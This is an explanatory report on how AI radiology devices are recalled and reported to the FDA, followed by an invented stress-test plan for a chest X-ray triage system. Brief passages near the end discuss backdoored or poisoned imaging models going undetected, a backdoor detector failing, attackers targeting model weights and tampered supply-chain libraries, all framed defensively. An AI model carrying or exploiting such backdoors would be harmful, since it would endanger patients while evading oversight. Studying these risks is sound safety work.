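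The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by risk. In class I, there is a reasonable chance of serious harm or death. In class II, any harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm is remote. In class III, the product is unlikely to cause harm. Under the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a company that starts a correction or removal to reduce a health risk must notify the agency within 10 working days. It does not have to report an improvement that addresses neither a health risk nor a violation. The FDA can order a recall but rarely has to.

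On 13 August 2025, Change Healthcare began recalling version 14.2.2 of its Radiology Solutions software because radiology reports might not be fully displayed, according to *FDA recall Z-0030-2026*. A doctor could therefore miss a finding in the missing text. The company had distributed the software in ten US states and Canada. Radiology Solutions is not known to use AI, but a recall of imaging AI would follow the same procedure.

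The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Change Healthcare Radiology Solutions Software* (2025) shows that the agency posted the recall on 2 October, 50 days after it began. A hospital that relied on the public database would have learned of the problem much later than one that received the company's letter. That letter should identify the affected version and explain what to do. The company may then have to check that customers have acted by contacting between 2% and 100% of them, depending on the recall. The FDA closes the recall once it is satisfied with the correction. The published reason is a "software issue", which does little to help other developers avoid the same fault.

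### What 943 reports contained

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, May 2025) analyzes MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 and links 943 of them to a set of 823 AI devices from all specialties. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of these reports, or 63%. The paper also states that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98%, but in its table the four most-reported product types account for 82%. Only two reports concerned devices under QAS, one of the FDA's two product codes for radiology triage software.

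Of the 943 reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 described injuries and two described deaths. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, and neither report linked the death to the device.

Many reports lacked basic facts.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
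| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure may be an error, since the counts in the paper (610 of 943) give 65%. Even 65% is well above the figure for other devices. Without a place or a date, an investigator cannot link a failure to one hospital's scanners or to an update.

One report concerned HeartFlow, which analyses CT scans of the heart's arteries. In January 2019 a patient received a negative result, later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent cardiac catheterisation. The company concluded that an analyst had made a mistake and that the software had worked properly. The report's "injury" label seems reasonable because a patient was hurt and the reporting rules also cover user error, though Babic and colleagues consider it wrong because the device did not cause the harm. However, a researcher who counts injuries without reading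 the descriptions would blame the algorithm.

### Studies of recalls

Three studies counted recalls across all specialties. Lin and colleagues found 113 recalls among the 691 devices whose public summaries they had reviewed. Software problems accounted for 85 of the recalls, including scans that were lost or sent to several patients. Other recalls, such as one for low battery life, had nothing to do with AI.

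*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls from a November 2024 search of the recall database. Of these, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors. Companies began 43.4% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices.

Many of the devices were new, so only early recalls could have happened yet. Lee and colleagues' survival analysis, which accounts for this, still shows that recalls were concentrated in the first year. Companies recalled an estimated 3.4% of devices within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five.

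The third study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed devices from authorisation until August 2024. It combined FDA records with safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries. Half of the recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

| Study | Devices | Recalled at least once |
|---|---|---|
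| Lin and colleagues | 691, all specialties | 40 (5.8%) |
| Lee and colleagues | 950, all specialties | 60 (6.3%) |
| Ren and colleagues | 903, all specialties | 43 (4.8%) |
| Ren and colleagues, radiology only | 692 | 30 (4.3%) |

A fourth study, by Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), covers only radiology. According to *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), the study found that 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had undergone software-version updates. It also found links between software defects, adverse events and recalls. An update may add a feature or support a new scanner, so the 44.9% is not a failure rate. But updates mean that the same product name may cover several different models, so a report needs to include the version number.

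### Why these figures are not failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses. MAUDE does not record how often anyone uses a device, and only some failures lead to a report. In simplified form,

reports = uses × failure rate × share traced to the device × share of those reported.

Suppose software gives a wrong result on 1% of 100,000 scans, or 1,000 times. If hospitals trace 5% of the errors to the software and report 10% of those, the FDA receives five reports. If more careful hospitals trace half of the errors and report half of those, it receives 250. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but a count of reports would make it look 50 times worse in the careful hospitals. The percentage of products recalled is also misleading, because it counts a product with one customer the same as a product with a thousand.

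Missed diagnoses are particularly hard to trace. If the software and the radiologist both miss a lung cancer that is found a year later, the hospital may treat this as the radiologist's error and never check what the software did. Doctors may also ignore a product they find unhelpful, and Babic and colleagues note that this would not normally lead to a report.

Some faults can't be seen in any single patient's result. If software gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease and only 30 have it, the software is badly wrong about the group, since about 80 should have had the disease. But no individual result is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease can still be healthy.

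Drift is also hard to record on a form with a field for the date of an event. If sensitivity slips from 90% to 85% over a year, the device didn't fail on any particular day. The manufacturer might eventually release a version updated with newer data, as González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*. If the manufacturer treats the update as an improvement rather than a correction of a health risk, the decline may never appear in the recall database.

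### Does a lack of validation cause recalls?

Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). They suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures. This is plausible, since a clinical study might reveal some of the diagnostic errors behind the recalls, though it would be much less likely to reveal a fault such as a weak battery.

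Company type does not fully explain the association. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls, and the 2.8 figure is adjusted for company type and medical specialty. However, "public company" covers both small software firms and makers of large scanners.

Product type may matter more. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. A scanner has more parts that can fail, and its maker may have obtained clearance with technical tests instead of a clinical study. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for product type.

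Their adjustment for device age was also crude because it only separated devices cleared before 2020 from later ones. A device cleared in January 2020 had years longer to be recalled than one cleared in 2024. Ren and colleagues handled age better by modelling the time to recall. In their raw figures, companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for hardware and other factors, they estimated that a typical radiology device had a 4.9% chance of being recalled in its first year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one.

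The model may understate the difference, because it is designed to pull weak effects towards zero and it adjusts for problems reported after sale, which could be how poor validation leads to a recall. For devices whose summaries did not make clear whether a study existed, the estimated risk of recall was 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95% interval, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference. The paper still describes this as an increased likelihood of recall, because it required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher.

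Neither study adjusted for the number of users. If each hospital using a product has a 0.1% chance per year of discovering a fault that leads to a recall, a product in 20 hospitals has a 2% yearly chance of recall, and an equally good product in 200 hospitals has an 18% chance. If devices without clinical studies tend to be more widely used, they will have more recalls even when they are no worse.

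The studies also rely on the incomplete public summaries. The association justifies a closer look at early failures but does not establish that a lack of validation caused them. A better study would compare similar products, count the scans each had analysed and include only recalls for faults that a clinical test could have found.

### Proposals for better reporting

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a more detailed incident report that records the software version, the condition of the input, the output, what the user did next, the effect on the patient and, where possible, the number of uses. These details would help an investigator tell whether a poor scan, a faulty model or a user's mistake caused the incident. But reporters already leave much simpler fields blank, so a longer form may only produce more gaps. The software could fill in the version and other technical details automatically.

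Babic and colleagues would also require manufacturers to tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use, and to report on performance. These reports could reveal drift that no single patient's case would expose. They admit that "significant" is vague and that a manufacturer may not know when a hospital's patient population changes. They also want independent investigations of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. Investigating first would improve accuracy but could delay warnings, so it would be safer to file first and correct the report later.

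The FDA could collect results routinely rather than wait for complaints. Such active surveillance, for example through a registry like Assess-AI, would supply the missing number of uses but cost more. Ren and colleagues favour a single surveillance system that combines several sources. In their data, 25 devices appeared only in the European notices, 36 only in the FDA's MAUDE reports and 16 in both.

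Lee and colleagues suggest stronger tests before sale, or clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. An expiry date would give companies a strong reason to finish their studies, but it could also force hospitals to stop using a helpful product because its maker could not afford a study. The evidence that missing validation causes recalls is too weak to show whether that risk is worth taking.

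In Britain, a draft of the Royal College of Radiologists' monitoring guidance defined a reportable incident more broadly than the American rules for hospitals do. Hospitals were to report near misses and events that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment, whether or not the vendor was involved. This would capture more missed findings but also produce more reports to investigate.

The FDA has so far concentrated on access to the data. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which publishes reports in real time and was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May. MAUDE data were still in use in August, when The Capitol Forum published its *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that AEMS does not change what companies must report, but warns that easier searches and automatic charts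 may lead more people to misread the data. This risk is a reason to display the data's limitations beside the charts while keeping the reports easy to find.

### No known reports of poisoning or tampered chips

None of these studies attributes a report or recall to poisoned training data or tampered hardware, and no such case involving imaging AI is publicly known. But the studies were not designed to find such cases. Lee and colleagues sorted recalls into five causes, none of which was tampering. Ren and colleagues used 27 broad problem categories, so they would probably have counted a poisoned model that missed brain bleeds as a software or output problem.

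The reporting system also depends on someone noticing harm, and a backdoored model's errors would look like ordinary missed diagnoses. Even the Contec monitor's hidden function was discovered through network traffic rather than an injury.

A simple calculation shows how little the absence of reports can rule out. If the expected number of successful attacks is *λ*, and people recognise and report a share *d* of them, the chance of receiving no reports is

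e^(−λd).

The chance of seeing no reports falls to 5% when the expected number of attacks, *λ*, is about 3 / *d*, where *d* is the fraction of attacks that people recognise and report. If that fraction were one in 100, there would still be a 5% chance of no reports after 300 expected attacks. The figure of 300 is an upper limit based on an invented detection rate, not an estimate of how many attacks have happened. The absence of reports is better evidence against attacks with obvious effects, such as software that suddenly flags every scan, because many hospitals would have complained.

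## A stress-test plan for one chest X-ray system

A stress test is meant to find failures that incident reports miss because no one noticed them. Testers run the system under conditions worse than normal use, including faults and attacks, and compare the results with a pass criterion set in advance.

The system in this example, its test figures and its pass marks are all invented. It searches adults' chest X-rays for a collapsed lung and moves suspicious ones to the front of the queue. The FDA would regulate it as triage software, so a radiologist still reads every X-ray. It runs on the hospital's own server with one graphics card and receives 200 X-rays a day from the PACS. Its model has 25.6 million weights, the same number as ResNet-50.

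### The standards behind the plan

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), a draft guide to applying the standard to machine learning, gives the standard's definition of risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates each risk, compares it with a limit, reduces it if necessary and keeps checking after sale. In this example, one hazard is a corrupted number in memory. It could cause the software not to flag a collapsed lung, and the harm would be delayed treatment.

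In its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA cites a 1996 statement that manufacturers should identify hazards "in both normal and fault conditions". A memory error is a fault condition, so a hazard analysis that ignores memory errors is incomplete. But the statement does not prescribe a test, and it accompanied a quality-system rule that the FDA largely replaced on 2 February 2026. The new rule incorporates ISO 13485, which requires a documented process for managing risk, but ISO 14971 remains voluntary in the United States.

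For risks specific to AI, the FDA's draft recommends CR34971, a report from the medical device standards body AAMI (Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation). However, the catalogue entry for that report (AAMI, 2022) states that TIR34971 has replaced it and that developers should not use CR34971 for new designs. According to GlobalSpec's *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), TIR34971 includes tables of example hazards and ways to control them.

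AAMI's consensus report CR515:2025 covers deliberate threats. According to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*, the report supplements AAMI's general standard on device security and addresses only threats that are unique to machine learning or affect it differently. It lists 15 types of threat, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. One is an attack through the supply chain, such as a compromised machine-learning library. AAMI (2026) says it issued a short consensus report because a full standard would have taken longer.

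The FDA lists CR515 in its database of recognised standards with the date 22 December 2025. 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment technicians, links the recognition to a Federal Register notice of 19 February 2026 and suggests that hospitals use the report when questioning vendors. Recognition does not make the report compulsory. The FDA's notice, *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2026), describes the list as an aid to manufacturers that "elect to declare conformity".

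The Health Sector Coordinating Council's cybersecurity group, a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organisations, issued guidance in November 2025. According to Tamang's summary, it identifies model poisoning, corrupted data and adversarial attacks as threats that call for secure design and a dedicated incident response plan. A hospital should therefore check that its alarms work and rehearse what staff do when one goes off.

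### Eight tests and their pass criteria

Throughout the plan, software under stress must either give the same result it would have given without the stress or withhold the result and warn staff. Most of the tests compare the software's output under stress with its own output without the stress, so they do not need a new reference standard. Software that rejected every X-ray would also pass, so the plan allows it to reject no more than 1% of ordinary X-rays.

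| Test | What the testers do | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded images | Blur 400 stored X-rays, add noise, crop the top of the lungs and flip left and right, in increasing steps | At each step, sensitivity falls by less than 5 percentage points on the X-rays the software accepts, and it warns staff about the rest |
| Unfamiliar scanner | Send 200 X-rays from a scanner that is not on the label | The software withholds all 200 results and names the scanner in its warning |
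| Corrupt DICOM headers | Send 10,000 randomly damaged files and 50 with plausible errors | The software never crashes, and it either rejects each file or gives the same result as for the undamaged original |
| Altered model file | Change one byte, substitute another model and restore an older signed version | The software refuses to run any of the three and alerts the hospital |
| Compromised component | Put an altered DICOM library, with its usual name and version number, among the files for a new release | The manufacturer's build system detects the change and stops |
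| Bit flips in memory | Flip one random bit in each of 3,000 trials | No silent failures |
| Changed graphics card or driver | Analyse 1,000 stored X-rays before and after the change | No result changes, no score moves by more than 0.001, and error-correcting memory is on |
| Lost connection | Disconnect the server for ten minutes, for two hours and during an update | Staff receive a warning within five minutes, and the software later analyses every waiting X-ray or lists it as missed |

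The next table shows who runs each test and whether US rules call for it. "Recommended" means that the FDA or a professional body advises this kind of test, but not necessarily these numbers.

| Test | Who runs it | When to repeat it | Where the result goes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded images | Manufacturer, then hospital | New model | Risk file, labelling, acceptance test | Recommended |
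| Unfamiliar scanner | Hospital and manufacturer | New scanner or protocol | Labelling, PCCP, acceptance test | Recommended; the law requires a list of compatible scanners |
| Corrupt DICOM headers | Manufacturer | Every release | Security report | Recommended |
| Altered model file | Outside testers | Every release and once a year | Security report | Recommended |
| Compromised component | Manufacturer | Every release and after a component alert | Security report | Recommended in general terms; the law requires an SBOM |
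| Bit flips in memory | Manufacturer | New model, number format or type of card | Risk file | Named nowhere |
| Changed graphics card or driver | Manufacturer for planned changes, hospital after a repair | Every change | Risk file, monitoring record | Named nowhere, though the manufacturer must validate its own design changes |
| Lost connection | Manufacturer, then hospital | Every release, network changes and a yearly drill | Security report, acceptance test, monitoring record | Recommended |

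No US law names any of the eight tests. The special controls for triage software let the manufacturer choose which faults to test, and section 524B lists no tests. A manufacturer could therefore omit the bit-flip test without breaking a specific rule, but if it omitted the header test, FDA reviewers would probably ask why.

The manufacturer's results go to the FDA with its application. The hospital's results usually stay at the hospital, so the plan requires staff to send every failure to the manufacturer. Otherwise, two hospitals could discover the same fault months apart.

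### Making the tests realistic

Randomly corrupting headers can reveal crashes but rarely produces a believable mistake, so testers should write some errors by hand. For example, one DICOM field specifies whether low pixel values appear black or white. If this field is wrong, the software may receive a negative of the X-ray, in which the dark air around a collapsed lung looks white. The software can check for this by comparing the brightness of the lungs and the background.

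If a technologist selects the wrong patient before taking the X-ray, the header will be complete and valid but will identify the wrong person. The software cannot detect this error from the file alone, so the manufacturer should record it as a remaining risk and the hospital should control it at the scanner.

A new graphics driver can change the scores even when it works correctly. The graphics card adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and a new driver may change the order, which changes the rounding. The effect is normally tiny but can push a borderline X-ray across the threshold. If no results change in a test of 1,000 X-rays, the true rate of changed results could still be as high as 0.3%, or about one every two days at this hospital. Comparing the scores as well as the results reveals problems earlier. A replacement card may also arrive with error correction switched off.

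The lost-connection test often exposes a design mistake, because a disconnected server cannot report its own disconnection. A program elsewhere on the network has to check for a regular signal from the server and alert staff when it stops. In its February 2026 cybersecurity guidance, the FDA recommends that devices withstand network outages, heavy traffic and irregular delays. It also asks manufacturers to consider what happens if an update fails at each stage. For example, a server that installs the new program but keeps the old model might run an untested combination.

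### Does any regulator ask for fault injection?

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting memory, computation or inputs to see how a system behaves. Regulators already recommend testing with corrupted inputs, such as damaged DICOM files, but no medical-device regulator is known to ask manufacturers to flip bits in a model's weights.

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance covers hardware as well as software, but its list of security tests does not include corrupting memory. In its draft AI guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to assess robustness to foreseeable changes in "input data and conditions of use". A manufacturer could treat a memory error as such a change, but the FDA doesn't mention memory errors there.

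In European law, the MDR's single-fault rule and Article 15 of the AI Act come a little closer to requiring a fault test, but neither prescribes one. A manufacturer might satisfy them by explaining that the server has error-correcting memory, without checking what the software does when the memory fails to correct an error.

### What a clean result proves

In each bit-flip trial, the tester flips one random bit in the memory that holds the weights and calculations, then sends the system a random X-ray from the 400. The tester flips the bit in software, after any error correction, to test what happens if a fault gets past it. The trial counts as a silent failure if the result changes and there is no alarm within an hour, which is how often this system checks its weights.

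Suppose that 3,000 trials produce no silent failures. If the true silent-failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n = 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%.

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. With 95% confidence, fewer than about one random fault in 1,000 causes a silent failure. This rate does not measure how often the software misreads X-rays. If one of the 3,000 faults had caused a silent failure, the upper limit would have risen to about 0.16%. The company would then need about 4,750 trials in total, with no further silent failures, to support the 0.1% claim.

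Most random flips are harmless, so a clean result may be weak evidence that the alarms work. If 1.5% of flips do severe damage, as estimated earlier for ResNet-50, about 45 of the 3,000 flips would be severe. Catching all 45 would show only that the alarms miss fewer than about 6% of severe faults. The company could learn more from another 300 trials that target the most damaging bits. If the alarms caught every one, the upper limit on the miss rate would fall to about 1%.

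None of this applies to faults that an attacker chooses. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the weights alone occupy about 819 million bits. If only one of those bits, when flipped, made the software miss collapsed lungs without an alarm, 3,000 random flips would have at most about a 1 in 270,000 chance of hitting it. An attacker with a copy of the model could search for that bit. The company needs a separate test in which skilled people try to find the worst bits. If they failed, that would show only that those people could not find them in the time they had.

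A backdoor scan that finds nothing needs similar caution, since Tamang's clustering detector flagged no images in the photograph experiment with 10% poisoning. A manufacturer that ran only that detector could not have told the poisoned model from a sound one.

### Should hardware and supply-chain tests be mandatory?

The most obvious objection is cost, which varies by test. If each bit-flip trial takes ten seconds, 3,000 trials take a little over eight hours on one card. Most of the expense is engineers' time to build the test, investigate failures and document the results. Searching a chip for a hidden circuit is far more expensive because it requires specialist equipment and may destroy the chip. Requiring every manufacturer to do this would be unreasonable, especially since finding no hidden circuit in one chip is weak evidence about the next batch.

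Hospitals would also bear some of the cost. Tamang notes that an executive order of 2 June 2026 directs US agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, obtain cybersecurity tools. The order also raises the possibility that federal grants could pay for advanced AI tools that find vulnerabilities. But it does not mention data poisoning or model manipulation, and the possibility of a grant is a poor reason to impose a new obligation.

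Opponents can also point out that, by the earlier estimate, stray bit flips rarely harm patients. Missing images are a far more common problem, as the Montreal results showed. A company with a limited budget should therefore test headers and connections first.

The argument is weaker for defective chips, and it does not apply to attacks because past data cannot show how likely an attack is. The same alarms may also catch several kinds of failure. For example, testing the system on stored X-rays with known answers can reveal a bad chip, a faulty driver or the wrong model, so the test is more useful than the rarity of any one cause suggests.

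ISO 13485 requires a device manufacturer to make sure that suppliers meet the manufacturer's specifications, and US law now incorporates that requirement. This applies to the graphics card even though the manufacturer did not design it and usually cannot inspect its circuits. The chip supplier can test the memory, but it does not know which errors would hide a collapsed lung. The manufacturer has less control when the hospital buys the server, so the labelling should specify the approved cards, drivers and memory settings, and the hospital should be responsible for using them.

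There is a stronger case for making supply-chain checks mandatory, because manufacturers must already supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), and checking each component against an approved hash adds little work. This would catch a library altered on its way to the manufacturer, but not malicious code in a genuine release, because the manufacturer would approve that release's hash.

The best rule would require the manufacturer to show that the software detects serious hardware faults and warns staff, rather than require tests with a fixed number of bit flips. A fixed number could mislead buyers, who might see that 3,000 random faults did no harm and conclude that the system is secure. The rule should be compulsory for software that files reports without a radiologist. For triage software, a recommendation is probably enough as long as radiologists read every scan independently.

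Manufacturers may face pressure to do more even without a new rule. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device companies, reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI products, including products whose only connection is a USB port. The firm gives no figures, and its examples concern data and privacy, not hardware faults.

### One component alert and the retests it triggers

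Suppose the developers of the system's DICOM library announce that a specially made image file can cause the library to write data outside its allotted memory, which might let an attacker take control of the server. The FDA cites two earlier sets of flaws in shared components, URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, that raised safety concerns about many types of medical device.

The company searches for the library in its SBOMs, including those for older product versions still in use. It finds the flaw in versions 3.0 and 3.1, which 140 hospitals use. Another 12 hospitals have version 2.4, which contains a different library. An attacker could change results for many patients, so the company treats the risk as uncontrolled. Section 524B then requires a patch as soon as possible, outside the normal update schedule. Meanwhile, the company tells hospitals to configure the server to accept files only from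 the PACS. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because an attacker may already control the hospital's network.

The company replaces the library and decides which tests to repeat.

| Test | Repeat it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt DICOM headers | Yes, with files that exploit the new flaw | The library reads these files |
| Compromised component | Yes | The build system has to recognise the new library and reject altered copies |
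| Altered model file | Yes | The patch replaces the program that checks the model |
| Lost connection | Yes, during the update | Hospitals will install the patch over the network |
| Degraded images and unfamiliar scanner | Only if the new library changes any pixels | The model itself is the same |
| Bit flips and changed graphics card | No | The weights, calculations, card and driver are the same |

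The company opens 1,000 stored X-rays with both versions of the library and compares the pixel values. If every value matches, the model receives the same input as before and the company can skip the two image tests. If any X-rays differ, the company needs to find out why and measure the effect on the results. If it skips a test, it records its reasons in the risk file so that a reviewer can challenge them.

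The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep the tools and tests they used to build the original product so that they can patch it quickly. Without them, an engineer may spend weeks recreating an old version before fixing it. The company must also decide whether it has to report the patch to the FDA as a correction.

Each hospital then installs the patch, records the new version and sends 20 X-rays with known answers through the whole system. This checks that images arrive, the model runs and alerts reach the radiologist's queue, but 20 X-rays are too few to measure accuracy. The company keeps the alert open until all 140 hospitals have installed the patch or taken the software out of use.
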